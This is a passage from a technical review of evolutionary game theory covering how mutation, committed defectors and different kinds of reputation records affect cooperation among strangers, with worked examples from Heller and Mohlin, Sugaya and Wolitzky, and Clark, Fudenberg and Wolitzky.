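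When mutations are rare, plain cooperators spread among punishers by drift, because the two earn the same payoff when there are no defectors. Defectors then invade. When the mutation rate u is above about 0.2, plain cooperators become the most common type. Punishers are always present to fine defectors, but fining lowers their own payoff, so cooperators who don't punish earn more. The effect is the opposite in the repeated game, because retaliating raises a TFT player's payoff. Without the option to punish, defectors outnumbered cooperators at every mutation rate.

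High values of u exaggerate the success of cooperation in this model. Two of its three strategies contribute, so at u = 0.5 random choice alone makes a third of the population contributors. The hump at u = 0.01 does not have this problem, because only one revision in a hundred is random.

Cooperation is more vulnerable when it depends on neighbours continuing to play the same strategy. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025), cooperators on a network survive by forming clusters. Frequent mutation can place defectors inside these clusters, and cooperation then collapses. In a well-mixed population, defectors keep reciprocators responsive to defection, but unconditional cooperators in a cluster cannot respond to defectors.

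### Noisy imitation is a different disturbance

Under Nowak's rule, players also often copy someone who earns less when the selection strength β is low. But they can only copy strategies already in use. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines mutation, or experimentation, as a change of strategy whose probability depends neither on payoffs nor on what others do. If everyone plays TFT, imitation noise of any size changes nothing, but even a small mutation rate u introduces defectors.

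In a cooperative state, noisy imitation weakens selection, so differences like 9d matter less and chance matters more. Random choice adds strategies, which can create such differences.

Some models mix the two. In Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks*, players on a network either cooperate or defect and do not look at their neighbours' payoffs at all. Each compares their own average payoff with an aspiration level that everyone shares, and switches action with probability

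$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s/\theta}}$$

where s measures satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 and θ, called the temperature, measures irrationality. At θ = 0.1 a fully satisfied player switches about once in 22,000 chances. At θ = 1 the same player switches 27% of the time. As θ grows further, everyone approaches a coin toss, and half of the population cooperates.

Like mutation, this noise can bring back an action that nobody uses, but its rate depends on payoffs. It doesn't produce the kind of rise and fall in cooperation that reciprocity does, because players choose an action rather than a rule for responding to others. However, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that at intermediate aspirations, cooperation can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as irrationality increases. Highly irrational players reach a cooperation level of one half in any game, so that level is not evidence about whether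 cooperation is robust.

### How often people choose at random

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured random switching in 400 students. The students were split into 25 groups of 16, and each played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, choosing one action for all four. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. The payoffs were 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents, so g = l = 1/2, as in the running example.

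Imitation cannot explain why a player switches actions when all four neighbours made the same choice as the player. Yet cooperators in that position switched to defection 28% of the time (in only 45 cases), and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (in 1,400 cases). A player who picks one of the two actions at random keeps the old one half the time, so these switching rates correspond to a u of 50% or more.

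A second estimate used all 5,760 decisions. In the first rounds, 38% of choices did not match the rule of copying the best-paid player in the neighbourhood, and that share fell by about 4% per round. Since half of random choices match the rule by luck, the fitted share of random choices, u, starts at 76% and falls to about 30% by round 25. A simulation with these rates reproduced the decline in cooperation from its initial 70%. It also reproduced the finding, which had surprised theorists, that fixed neighbours did not lead to more cooperation than changing ones, because random switching kept clusters of cooperators from lasting.

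These rates are far higher than models that assume rare mutation allow. Such models require u to be well below one over the square of the population size, which is 1 in 256 for groups of 16. The assumption is common in work on reciprocity, including Stewart and Plotkin's study of evolving payoffs and Baek and colleagues' comparison of memory lengths, because it makes simulations much faster. Their findings about drift from reciprocity to ALLC may therefore apply better to genetic evolution than to people learning from one another.

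But the human rates are also off the hump, closer to the valley, where random choice is so common that ALLD does best. If the decline of 4% per round continued, u would take more than 80 rounds to reach 3%. Most models hold u constant, as *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (2021) points out, so they do not cover a population that passes through the valley on its way to the hump.

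The comparison is also rough because the experiment recorded actions, while the models track strategies. A WSLS player surrounded by defectors cooperates in the next round without changing strategy, and a player may defect among cooperators hoping for a large one-off gain, as Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the switching they counted as random was probably deliberate, so the true u is likely lower than their estimates. It would have to be at least ten times lower to reach the range in which Tkadlec and colleagues found the most cooperation.

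## Fixed defectors and random players in large populations

The fifth test adds a small share of committed players, who never change strategy, and checks whether the other players still have an incentive to cooperate. Under continual mutation, a player who happens to pick ALLD soon copies someone more successful. Selection cannot remove committed defectors this way because they never copy anyone, so the other players must keep playing against them.

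Cooperation easily withstands fixed defectors when partners stay together for a whole match. If 5% of the players in the running example always defect and the rest use TFT, a TFT player earns 18.95 and a defector earns 2.85. Players who toss a coin in every round are harder to withstand, but TFT still earns more than ALLD until these random players make up about 76% of the population.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain when strangers meet for only one round. The victim of a defection cannot retaliate, so any threat of punishment has to come from the rest of the community.

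### Punishment by contagion

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that strangers can cooperate even if each knows only what happened in their own matches. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against every later partner.

A single defection then spreads like an infection. At first the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so half of a population of 100 defects after about six rounds, and half of a population of 10,000 after about 13. In this contagion equilibrium, a patient player avoids defecting first because defection will eventually reach their own partners.

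Ellison saw that this arrangement is vulnerable to a single "crazy" player who always defects, because that player starts the epidemic whatever the others do. In a population of 100, cooperation then lasts about six more rounds, and a player gains almost nothing by holding back from defecting. Heller and Mohlin point out that even players who have long met only cooperators will think the epidemic has probably begun.

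Occasional mistakes do less damage than fixed defectors. Ellison's equilibrium survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. In the main version, everyone sees the same random signal, so all players can stop punishing at the same time. This restores cooperation after a mistake, but a player who defects in every round would immediately start defection spreading again.

Another mechanism, the belief-free equilibrium, makes players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose strangers play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 and see each other's last move. They always help someone who has just helped, and with probability 2/3 they help someone who has just defected. Helping lowers a patient player's payoff by 1 now and raises the next partner's chance of helping by 1/3, which is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1. Neither action is better, so everyone is willing to follow the rule.

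When g and l differ, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner is about to do. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that players can still be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This is possible because players in a large population react to their partners' records rather than their own, so a player's record doesn't predict their next move.

Committed players remove the indifference when g and l differ. Someone whose record contains defections is now more likely to be a committed defector, and so more likely to defect again. This gives players more reason to defect against people with bad records if l is larger than g, and against people with good records if g is larger than l.

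### Why defection wins when g exceeds l

In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player sees k randomly chosen past actions of the current partner and reacts only to the number of defections among them. A share ε of an infinite population follows fixed rules, and the remaining "normal" players maximise their long-run average payoff. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria as ε shrinks to zero.

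Universal defection by normal players is always an equilibrium if the share ε of committed players is small enough. If all normal players defect, one who instead cooperates with probability α loses at least α × min(g, l) per round. Only committed players could reward this cooperation, and the reward is at most ε × k × α × (l + 1). Defection is therefore the best reply whenever ε is below min(g, l)/(k(l + 1)), which is one player in eight when g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2.

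When g is larger than l, no other perfect equilibrium exists, for the following reason:

1. A player's record depends on how often they defect, not on whom they defect against. For any given rate of defection, it is best to defect where the gain is largest, which is against partners who will probably cooperate.
2. All normal players therefore defect on the partners who look most cooperative and cooperate with those who look least cooperative.
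3. A player who always defects looks the least cooperative of all, so normal players treat this player at least as well as anyone else. The defector also gains g or l in every round, and so earns more than the others.

The argument assumes some variety in how often the committed players defect, because records would carry no information if everyone defected at exactly the same rate. It also assumes that players react only to the sample they see. When Heller and Mohlin let players use their own history as well, they could prove only that full cooperation fails, and they conjecture that partial cooperation might survive.

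### The cooperative rule when l exceeds g

When l is larger than g and players see at least two past actions, essentially one rule supports full cooperation: cooperate after seeing no defections, defect after seeing two or more, and sometimes defect after seeing exactly one.

Some players have to punish a single defection. Otherwise a player could defect in a small fraction η of matches and gain ηg, while the chance that a partner sees two of these defections is only of order η².

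But not everyone who sees a defection can punish it. On average, k later partners see each defection. If all of them responded by defecting, every defection would lead to at least two more, and cooperation would collapse as it does under contagion.

Since some players defect after observing one defection and others don't, both choices must be equally good in that case. A partner whose sample shows two defections is more likely to defect, and because l is larger than g, a player gains more by defecting against that partner. Defecting harms the player's own record equally in both cases, so defection is strictly better after two observed defections. By the same reasoning, cooperation is strictly better when the sample shows none.

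Heller and Mohlin work through an example with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, in which the committed players toss a coin whatever they see. One-sixth of the normal players are strict and defect after seeing one defection, while the other five-sixths are lenient and defect only after seeing two. If 1% of the population is committed, samples of two actions look roughly like this:

| Partner | No defections | One defection | Two defections |
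|---|---|---|---|
| Committed coin-tosser | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Strict normal player | 96.5% | 3.5% | almost never |
| Lenient normal player | 99.5% | 0.5% | almost never |
| Random partner | 98.25% | 1.5% | 0.25% |

Suppose a player sees one defection. Coin-tossers account for a third of such cases, so the partner defects with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The expected gain from defecting is then 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3.

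On average, two later partners will see the defection. If a share q of normal players is strict, each of these partners defects in response with probability q, and each such defection lowers the player's payoff by l + 1 = 4. The expected total loss is 8q, which equals 4/3 when q is 1/6.

Selection keeps the strict players near this share. When they are rarer, defecting on a partner with one defection raises a player's payoff, so strict players earn more than lenient ones and multiply. They earn less than lenient players if they become more common. The share stays well below one-half, the level at which defections would multiply without limit.

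Normal players in this state defect in about 0.5% of their matches, so in total they commit about half as many defections as the committed 1%. On average, every three defections cause only one more. The calculation ignores terms in ε², so it is reliable only when committed players are rare.

### How well the rule holds up

Perfect equilibrium is a fairly weak requirement, because it asks only that cooperation survive with some mix of committed players. Heller and Mohlin therefore added three further checks:

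- *Strict perfection.* Cooperation must survive every possible mix of committed players.
- *Evolutionary stability.* Cooperation must pass the usual test while the committed players are present.
- *Robustness.* If the samples people see are slightly distorted, they must keep cooperating almost always.

The cooperative rule passes all three. In the example, replacing the coin-tossers with committed players who defect 90% of the time lowers the share of strict players from 17% to about 14%. Normal players defect more than twice as often as before, in about 1.2% of matches for each 1% of committed players, but they remain cooperative. The mixture of strict and lenient players is evolutionarily stable because each type does relatively badly against its own type.

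These results still hold when players make errors of action and observation, even if observation errors are far more common than committed players. Cooperation also survives in a more conventional model, where the game has a first round and players discount the future and see their partner's latest k actions. It then requires a continuation probability above l/(l + 1), which is 3/4 in the example.

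However, strict perfection may not hold in the conventional model, where committed players can react to their own past. Heller and Mohlin suspect that cooperation would fail if committed players usually defected when their own record was mostly clean but usually cooperated after two or more recent defections. Players would then do well to cooperate with a partner who had only defections on record, which would reward constant defection.

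Seeing a single past action is not enough to guarantee cooperation. Only a share q of normal players then punish, so someone who always defects still earns 1 + g in the remaining matches. Cooperation can survive only if g is below 1, and the exact limit depends on how the committed players behave. If they choose their actions by tossing a coin, g can be at most 1/2.

In the donation game, many strategies still support cooperation as a perfect equilibrium, but only defection is evolutionarily stable. Reciprocity in this running example, which looks very secure when partners stay together, is therefore fragile among strangers.

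Experiments loosely support the theory. Heller and Mohlin report that people who saw three to six past actions typically cooperated 50% to 75% of the time in games with g = l. In the one experiment they found with unequal values, g = 0.8 and l = 0.4, people cooperated only 30% to 50% of the time, even though they saw ten past actions and some other information.

This difference is in the predicted direction, but it comes from comparing separate experiments, and 30% is far from universal defection. Raising l while keeping g fixed would be a better test. A higher l should make cooperation easier among strangers with records, but it usually makes cooperation harder between fixed partners, who need a continuation probability of about (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

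### What players can see about past matches

Players may learn more or less about a partner's past match than what the partner did in it. For example, they may learn only whether the match ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict, as when two traders blame each other and no outsider can tell who cheated.

If a share q of normal players punish a single conflict, defecting on a cooperator gains g and costs kq(l + 1). Deterrence therefore requires kq to be at least g/(l + 1). But a one-sided defection now puts a conflict on the records of both players, including the victim, so it causes 2kq further defections. To prevent these from multiplying, kq must stay below 1/2. Both conditions can hold only if

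$$g < \frac{l+1}{2}.$$

In the donation game this means b > 2c, the same condition that WSLS needs between fixed partners when mistakes are rare.

The limit is the same if players see both actions in each sampled match, but for a different reason. When g is above (l + 1)/2, kq must exceed 1/2 to deter defection. In Heller and Mohlin's simplified version of the argument, kq is also the probability that someone seen defecting on a cooperator is a normal player punishing someone. That person is then more likely to be a punisher than a committed defector, while mutual defection usually involves a committed player. Players would therefore rather defect on someone seen in mutual defection, which removes the extra penalty for defecting on a cooperator.

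The table gives the conditions for full cooperation, leaving aside exact ties between the two sides of an inequality.

| What players see | Cooperation can survive if | Does it survive any mix of committed players? |
|---|---|---|
| One action by the partner | g < l and g < 1 | no |
| Two or more actions by the partner | g < l | yes |
| Whether there was a conflict, in two or more matches | g < (l + 1)/2 | yes |
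| Both players' actions, in two or more matches | g < (l + 1)/2 | no |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators, in two or more matches | always | no |

Fixed defectors cause the failures in the last two rows. If committed players nearly always defect, normal players always defect on them. Anyone seen on either side of a one-sided defection is then probably a normal player, so seeing this no longer gives a reason to defect. Cooperation in these two settings depends on committed players who defect less consistently.

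### When one more defector goes unnoticed

Ellison also called the assumption that everyone in a large population is rational "fairly implausible". *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, N players repeatedly play an anonymous game, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others take each action. A prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched strangers is such a game if players choose before learning anything about their partner. Each player may be a "bad" type who always defects.

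Their central lemma compares the payoffs of rational and bad players, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The comparison uses a rational player who decides to defect in every round.

1. If n of the other players are bad, the population now behaves exactly as it would in equilibrium with n + 1 bad players. The deviator earns what a bad player earns in that case.
2. Nobody knows the number of bad players. If n and n + 1 are almost equally likely, the deviator's expected payoff is almost the same as the payoff of bad players in equilibrium.
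3. In equilibrium this deviation cannot be profitable, so rational players must earn at least about as much as bad ones.

To make "almost" precise, let q_n be the probability, as a rational player sees it, that n of the others are bad. By always defecting, this player shifts the whole distribution up by one. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and the shifted distribution give to any set of numbers. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat Δ as a measure of how detectable the deviation is. Writing u_n^R and u_n^B for the payoffs of rational and bad players when there are n bad players, the lemma is

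$$\sum_n q_n u_n^R \;\ge\; \sum_n q_n u_n^B - \Delta.$$

The distribution of bad players is smooth if Δ tends to zero as the population grows. This happens if each player is bad with the same fixed probability, independently of the others. Δ is then the probability of the most likely number of bad players. With one bad player expected in a large population, Δ is about 1/e, or 0.37. With a larger expected number n, Δ is close to 1/√(2πn), which is 0.04 for n = 100.

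The lemma is damaging for cooperation because defectors always do better than cooperators within any given round. Let κ be the smallest lead that a defector can have over a cooperator in the same round. In a large population κ is close to min(g, l)/(1 + g + l). If rational players cooperate in a share γ of rounds, bad players earn at least γκ more than they do, apart from the case with no bad players at all. The lemma allows a lead of at most Δ, and a correction for that special case gives

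$$\gamma \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)\Delta.$$

With the running example's g = l = 1/2, κ is 1/4 and the limit is 5Δ:

| Expected number of bad players | Δ | Highest possible cooperation rate of rational players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.13 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 2% |

If 1% of players are bad, the last row describes a population of a million. These figures are upper limits, so actual cooperation may be much lower. If the distribution is smooth, rational players almost always defect in every Nash equilibrium as the population grows.

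Patience cannot help sustain cooperation here, although it usually does in repeated games. The limit holds for any continuation probability, even if everyone sees every past action. A community can deter defection only by reacting to it, which here means reacting to one more defector than expected. When the population is large and the number of defectors is uncertain, one more hardly changes the likely total.

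The bad players can undermine cooperation without being malicious or foolish. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the lemma to a market in which firms try to collude by keeping output low and prices high, but a few may not realise this and simply produce the ordinary competitive quantity. With linear demand, total industry profits fall to zero as the number of firms grows.

The theorem has exceptions. If everyone knew that exactly ten players were bad, an eleventh defector would show that a normal player had defected, and Δ would be 1. Δ would also be 1 if everyone knew that the number of bad players was even, an example that Sugaya and Wolitzky call artificial. If the expected number of bad players remains one as the population grows, Δ stays at 0.37 and the theorem doesn't rule out cooperation.

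The result still holds when some pairs are more likely to meet than others, as long as the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of meeting is below 1 + g. With g = 1/2, this allows a ratio of up to about 1.22. The theorem therefore does not cover populations in which people mostly meet their neighbours.

### Players who can be identified

The most important exception is a population in which players can recognize their opponents. Each player can then treat their interactions with each opponent as a separate repeated game, and refuse to cooperate again with anyone who has defected on them. Players who defect lose the cooperation of each opponent they defect on, but do not disturb cooperation among the others.

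The drawback is that in a large population any two players rarely meet. A defector gains g now and loses 1 at each later meeting with the victim, so to deter defection among N players, the expected number of remaining rounds must be at least g(N − 1). In a population of 1,001 with g = 1/2, that is 500 rounds. The patience required for contagion grows only with the logarithm of N, but contagion fails when there are bad players.

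Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, asked when players' ability to identify one another is enough to sustain cooperation. The answer depends on whether a group can hold a defector's payoff below the population average. They call an action population dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than the average, by an amount proportional to the share of players doing something else. If bad players always take such an action and their number has a smooth distribution, rational players almost always take it too, even though everyone can identify everyone else.

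In the prisoner's dilemma with known partners, defecting on everyone is not population dominant, because the others can cooperate among themselves and defect only on the defector. If all players see all past actions, there is an equilibrium in which rational players always cooperate with one another. The patience this equilibrium requires does not increase with population size.

Their proof of a more general result shows how a group can separate rational players from bad ones. Rational players reveal themselves in the first round by doing something a bad player would never do. From then on, they play as if they knew who was bad.

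Letting players pay each other does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose players can either work for a common good or shirk, and can send each other payments, 1% of which is lost in transfer. A shirker who pays nobody still benefits from everyone else's work. The others can reward workers, but only with their own money, so their average payoff does not rise above the shirker's. Work therefore disappears in large populations. Involuntary fines on shirkers would restore it, as would a group of paymasters whom everyone knows to be rational, but the paymasters would not restore it if each might be committed to paying nothing.

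Another of their examples shows how large spillovers must be to undermine cooperation. Cooperating costs C, gives the partner B and gives everyone else X. One cooperative act then raises the average payoff of the N players by (B − C + (N − 2)X)/N, and raises an uninvolved defector's payoff by X. The defector gains more than the average if X > (B − C)/2. With B = 3 and C = 1, this threshold is 1. Cooperation can survive bad players if X is below the threshold, but almost vanishes as the population grows if X is above it, because the defector gains too much from other people's cooperation.

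### Why the answers differ

The three models reach different conclusions about the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Sampled records | Anonymous partners | Known partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player knows about the partner before acting | k of the partner's past actions | nothing | the partner's whole history |
| Committed players | a vanishing share, with various fixed rules | each player has a fixed chance of always defecting | each player has a fixed chance of always defecting |
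| Population | infinite | finite and growing | finite, of any size |
| Strategies | depend only on the sample | unrestricted | unrestricted |
| Can the others cooperate? | yes, if g < l and k is at least 2 | almost never in large populations | yes, if they are patient |

The first two columns differ in whether players can connect past behaviour to their current partner. Heller and Mohlin's population is also very large and contains an unknown mix of committed players, yet a player who switches to constant defection earns close to 0 while the others earn nearly 1. Each new partner sees two of that player's defections and responds, so nobody needs to notice that the number of defectors has risen. In the anonymous game, a complete archive of past actions would not help, because players cannot look up a partner whose identity they don't know.

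When g is larger than l, the results for cooperation depend on whether players see a sample of a partner's record or know the partner. A sample shows that someone defected but not why, so punishing a cheat damages the punisher's record as much as cheating does. With complete histories, everyone can tell punishment from cheating. GrimK does not distinguish them, because it only counts a player's defections.

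## Cooperation based on records of past defections

Strangers could see a running count of a partner's past defections instead of a small sample of past actions. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* and proved that the model's cooperative steady states can survive small numbers of mutants.

In the model, an infinite population of players meets at random for one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player survives to the next round with probability γ, so a life lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, and newcomers with a record of 0 replace those who leave. Defecting adds 1 to a player's record. Cooperating leaves it unchanged, except that with probability ε the act is recorded as a defection because of a slip or a recording error. Partners see only each other's records.

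Under the GrimK rule, two players cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and otherwise both defect. Clark and colleagues call anyone with a record below K a cooperator. Records never improve, so a player who lives long enough reaches K and defects for the rest of their life.

Even the most cooperative player's record gets worse. Noise adds to it, and so does every justified defection against a partner with a bad record. Let μ be the share of cooperators and β the probability that a player with a good record lives long enough to collect one more recorded defection. In a steady state,

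$$\mu = 1-\beta^K,\qquad \beta=\frac{\gamma\,(1-(1-\varepsilon)\mu)}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)\mu}.$$

If K stays fixed while lives get longer, almost everyone ends up with a bad record, so K has to grow with life expectancy. With lives of 1,000 rounds and almost no noise, K = 361 allows a steady state with 70% cooperators.

### Two limits on the share of good records

K acts as an allowance of defections. Suppose lives are long and noise is rare. A player with a good record earns 1 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector, or μ per round on average, and uses up one unit of the allowance at each meeting with a defector, which happens every 1/(1 − μ) rounds on average. An extra defection therefore shortens the player's time in good standing by 1/(1 − μ) rounds, which lowers their total payoff by μ/(1 − μ), but only if the player lives long enough to use up the whole allowance.

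Newborns are the most tempted to cheat a cooperator, because they may die before using up their allowance of defections. A newborn uses up the allowance with probability β^K, which equals 1 − μ. The expected loss from cheating is therefore (1 − μ) × μ/(1 − μ) = μ. The gain is g, so newborns cooperate only if g < μ.

A player with K − 1 defections has the opposite temptation, to cooperate with a defector when the rule requires defection, because one more defection would ruin their record. Cooperating lowers their current payoff by l but preserves a good record worth μ/(1 − μ). The player therefore follows the rule only if μ/(1 − μ) < l, or equivalently μ < l/(1 + l).

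Players with records in between are less tempted in either direction, so the two limits are enough:

$$g < \mu < \frac{l}{1+l}.$$

A share of cooperators can satisfy both limits only if g < l/(1 + l). Clark and colleagues proved that, as γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, a suitable K brings the share as close as desired to any value that satisfies both. The largest share that can be approached is therefore l/(1 + l). They also proved that no other rule does better if bad records are permanent and two players cooperate exactly when both have good records.

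With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the share of cooperators can lie between 50% and 71%. Even at 71%, both partners have good records in only 51% of matches, and the other matches end in mutual defection.

The running example fails the test. With g = l = 1/2, newborns cooperate only if more than half of the population has a good record, but players close to the threshold follow the rule only if less than a third has one. No value of K satisfies both conditions. With g still at 1/2, the example could pass only if l were above 1, which means the victim of a defection would lose more than 2 instead of 1.

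### The robustness theorem

These limits ensure that no single player gains by breaking the rule. A group of mutants can also change how many people have good records, which changes everyone else's incentives. Clark and colleagues call a GrimK equilibrium with cooperator share μ "steady-state robust to mutants" if, for every other threshold K′ and every margin α > 0, there is a limit δ̄ > 0 with the following property. Whenever a share of players smaller than δ̄ uses GrimK′ and everyone else uses GrimK,

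- there is a steady state in which the share of cooperators among the GrimK players is within α of μ, and
- playing GrimK is strictly optimal.

Always defecting is the case K′ = 0, so the definition covers ALLD mutants.

They prove that if g < l/(1 + l), there is a family of GrimK equilibria whose cooperator share approaches l/(1 + l) as γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0. These equilibria are steady-state robust to mutants once γ is close enough to 1 and ε close enough to 0.

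The second condition follows from strictness. Every player loses something by breaking the rule, so a small enough change in the share of good records does not make breaking it profitable.

The first condition is harder to prove because bad records lead to more bad records. If mutants slightly reduce the share of good records, GrimK players meet more partners with bad records, defect more often and reach their own defection limits sooner. The proof adds a few mutants to the steady-state equations and shows that the solution changes only slightly.

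When lives are long and noise is rare, a fall of one percentage point in the share μ of good records causes a further fall of about −ln(1 − μ) points. This is 0.8 points when μ is 56%, 1.2 points when μ is 70%, and exactly one point when μ = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. At that share, a small disturbance neither shrinks nor grows to first order, and the steady state may disappear.

The example with lives of 1,000 rounds shows how this can happen. With K = 361, there are steady states at 56% and 70%. As K rises towards 368, the two get closer until they merge at 63%. Above 368, neither exists. A few mutants can have the same effect as a small change in K, so a population at 63% may have no steady state nearby. The proof therefore uses only shares other than 1 − 1/e, which is about 63%. If l/(1 + l) equals 1 − 1/e, the shares can approach it from below.

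### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees a steady state near the old one, but not that the population returns to it. The population generally does not return when the share of cooperators is above 63%, lives are long, and noise is rare, because each fall in good records then causes a larger one. A population slightly below the 70% steady state falls towards 56%, where cooperation is still an equilibrium if g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. A population slightly above 70% rises until so many records are good that newborns gain by cheating.

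The largest share in the theorem, l/(1 + l), is above 63% when l is greater than about 1.72, so the most cooperative equilibria that pass the test are unstable in this sense for those values of l. In simulations by Clark and colleagues with shorter lives and more noise, GrimK′ mutants died out.

The definition also covers only mutants who all use the same GrimK′ rule. A lone player with any other strategy earns less than the residents, because GrimK is strictly optimal. But the theorem does not cover how records change when, say, 1% of players cooperate with everyone. The limit δ̄ may also depend on K′ and α, so the theorem gives no single invasion barrier.

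Universal defection is also a strict equilibrium in this model. Clark and colleagues suggest only that random mutation might move a population out of it. They also assume that everyone agrees on each player's record. They expect little to change if opinions differ but partners learn each other's opinions before acting, and they leave open the case where partners do not learn them.

### Image scoring and standing

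Clark and colleagues designed GrimK to avoid the weaknesses of two older reputation systems. The first is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it as the Scoring norm with a running total of helps minus refusals instead of a good or bad label.

Under image scoring, players have no incentive to discriminate between recipients. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by the same amount whoever the recipient is, and it raises the helper's score by the same amount. Someone who gains by helping a person with a good score therefore gains just as much by helping a person with a bad one. Players are willing to help one and not the other only if they are indifferent between helping and not helping, so image scoring is never a strict equilibrium.

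The economist Robert Sugden proposed the standing rule in 1986. Under this rule, refusing to help someone in bad standing does not lower a player's own standing, so players strictly prefer to help only those in good standing.

But standing requires much more information. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Bob, an onlooker needs to know Bob's standing at the time, which depends on how Bob treated Carl and on Carl's standing, and so on. People may not reason this way either, since Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people regard justified refusals as justified.

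| | Image scoring | Standing | GrimK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player's record depends on | their own actions | their own actions and their partners' standing | their own actions |
| Players react to | the partner's record | the partner's standing, and in some versions their own | both records |
| Do players strictly prefer to follow the rule? | never | yes, if a good reputation is valuable enough | yes, if g < μ < l/(1 + l) |

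GrimK works with simple records for the same reason Heller and Mohlin's rule does. When l is larger than g, a player gains more by defecting against a partner who will defect than against one who will cooperate.

### Which records can support full cooperation

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, asked what any rule, not just GrimK, could achieve with a given kind of record. A first-order record depends only on the player's own actions. A second-order record also depends on what the partner did in each match, but not on the partner's record.

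If g is at least as large as l, the only strict equilibrium with first-order records is for everyone to defect:

1. When two players with the same record meet, they take the same action.
2. If they cooperate, each prefers cooperating to a gain of g from defecting. Defecting against a defector gains only l, which is no larger, and does the same damage to the record. They therefore cooperate with defectors too.
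3. If they defect, the same reasoning in reverse shows that they defect against everyone.
4. So nobody reacts to a partner's record. A bad record has no consequences, and defecting is always best.

Cooperation can become nearly universal as players' lives grow long and noise becomes rare if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². Otherwise everyone defects. This result assumes that partners never settle on an outcome when both would prefer another one that neither has a reason to abandon.

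The condition g < 1 comes from the way bad records spread. Suppose that one defection ruins a record and that a player expects to live m more rounds. A player who cheats loses m rounds of cooperation, so cheating is unprofitable if g < m. Cooperating with a defector in order to protect one's own record is unprofitable if m < l. A player with a ruined record meets m later partners, who defect in response and ruin their own records. Bad records therefore multiply unless m < 1, and since g < m, g must also be below 1.

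This calls for short lives, but the theorem concerns long ones. Clark and colleagues solve this by splitting each record into many separate threads, so that players react only to what happened in every Nth earlier round. Each thread behaves like a short life. With g = 0.5, l = 2.5 and lives of 1,000 rounds, N has to be between about 700 and 1,100. A player might react to what the partner did 900 rounds ago and ignore everything since. This proves that full cooperation is possible, but it is hard to imagine people following such a rule. GrimK achieves less cooperation, but people could plausibly follow it.

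When g is 1 or more, cooperation needs some players who cooperate even with defectors. Clark and colleagues call them supercooperators. In their construction, supercooperators are one recorded defection away from permanent bad standing and cooperate to protect their records. Defectors exploit them, but supercooperators' records worsen more slowly, so fewer players become defectors. If supercooperators make up a share s of the population, always defecting earns s(1 + g) per round. This must be less than the 1 that cooperators earn, so s must be less than 1/(1 + g). To deter cheating, the share of ordinary conditional cooperators plus s(l − g) must also exceed g. Both conditions can hold only if l > g + g².

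Second-order records can support full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, including the running example. A player stays in good standing as long as every match is recorded as mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A player in bad standing always defects, so the partner's action shows whether a defection was justified. This avoids the endless chain of judgements that the standing strategy requires.

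| Payoffs | GrimK | Best possible with first-order records | Second-order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5, l = 0.5 (running example) | no cooperation | no cooperation | full cooperation |
| g = 1, l = 0.5 (Axelrod's payoffs) | no cooperation | no cooperation | full cooperation |
| g = 0.5, l = 2.5 | up to 71% good records | full cooperation | full cooperation |
| g = 1, l = 1.5 | no cooperation | no cooperation | full cooperation |
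| g = 1, l = 3 | no cooperation | full cooperation, with supercooperators | full cooperation |

Heller and Mohlin's rule supports cooperation in the fourth row because g is smaller than l. Some players in their equilibrium are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the equilibrium is not strict and the 2021 result does not rule it out.

First-order records are also enough if players can refuse to play and refusing gives a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. Players then have no incentive to refuse to play with a cooperator, so a community can ignore refusals and penalise only defections.

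### Players who can edit their records

All these results assume that players cannot tamper with their records. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets players erase any entry they dislike, as restaurants do when they pay customers to remove bad reviews. He cites a study of eBay in which only 0.07% of reviews were negative, although a survey found many more dissatisfied buyers.

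A player who can erase entries can always keep their present record, so their prospects never get worse. They cooperate only when cooperating improves their prospects, which can happen only a limited number of times. Cooperation therefore almost disappears in a population of very long-lived players, however patient they are.

At intermediate lifespans, some cooperation can survive, but only if g is larger than l. In Pei's construction, seniors are players who have cooperated at least once, and they defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors. This works because a player gives up less payoff by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator.

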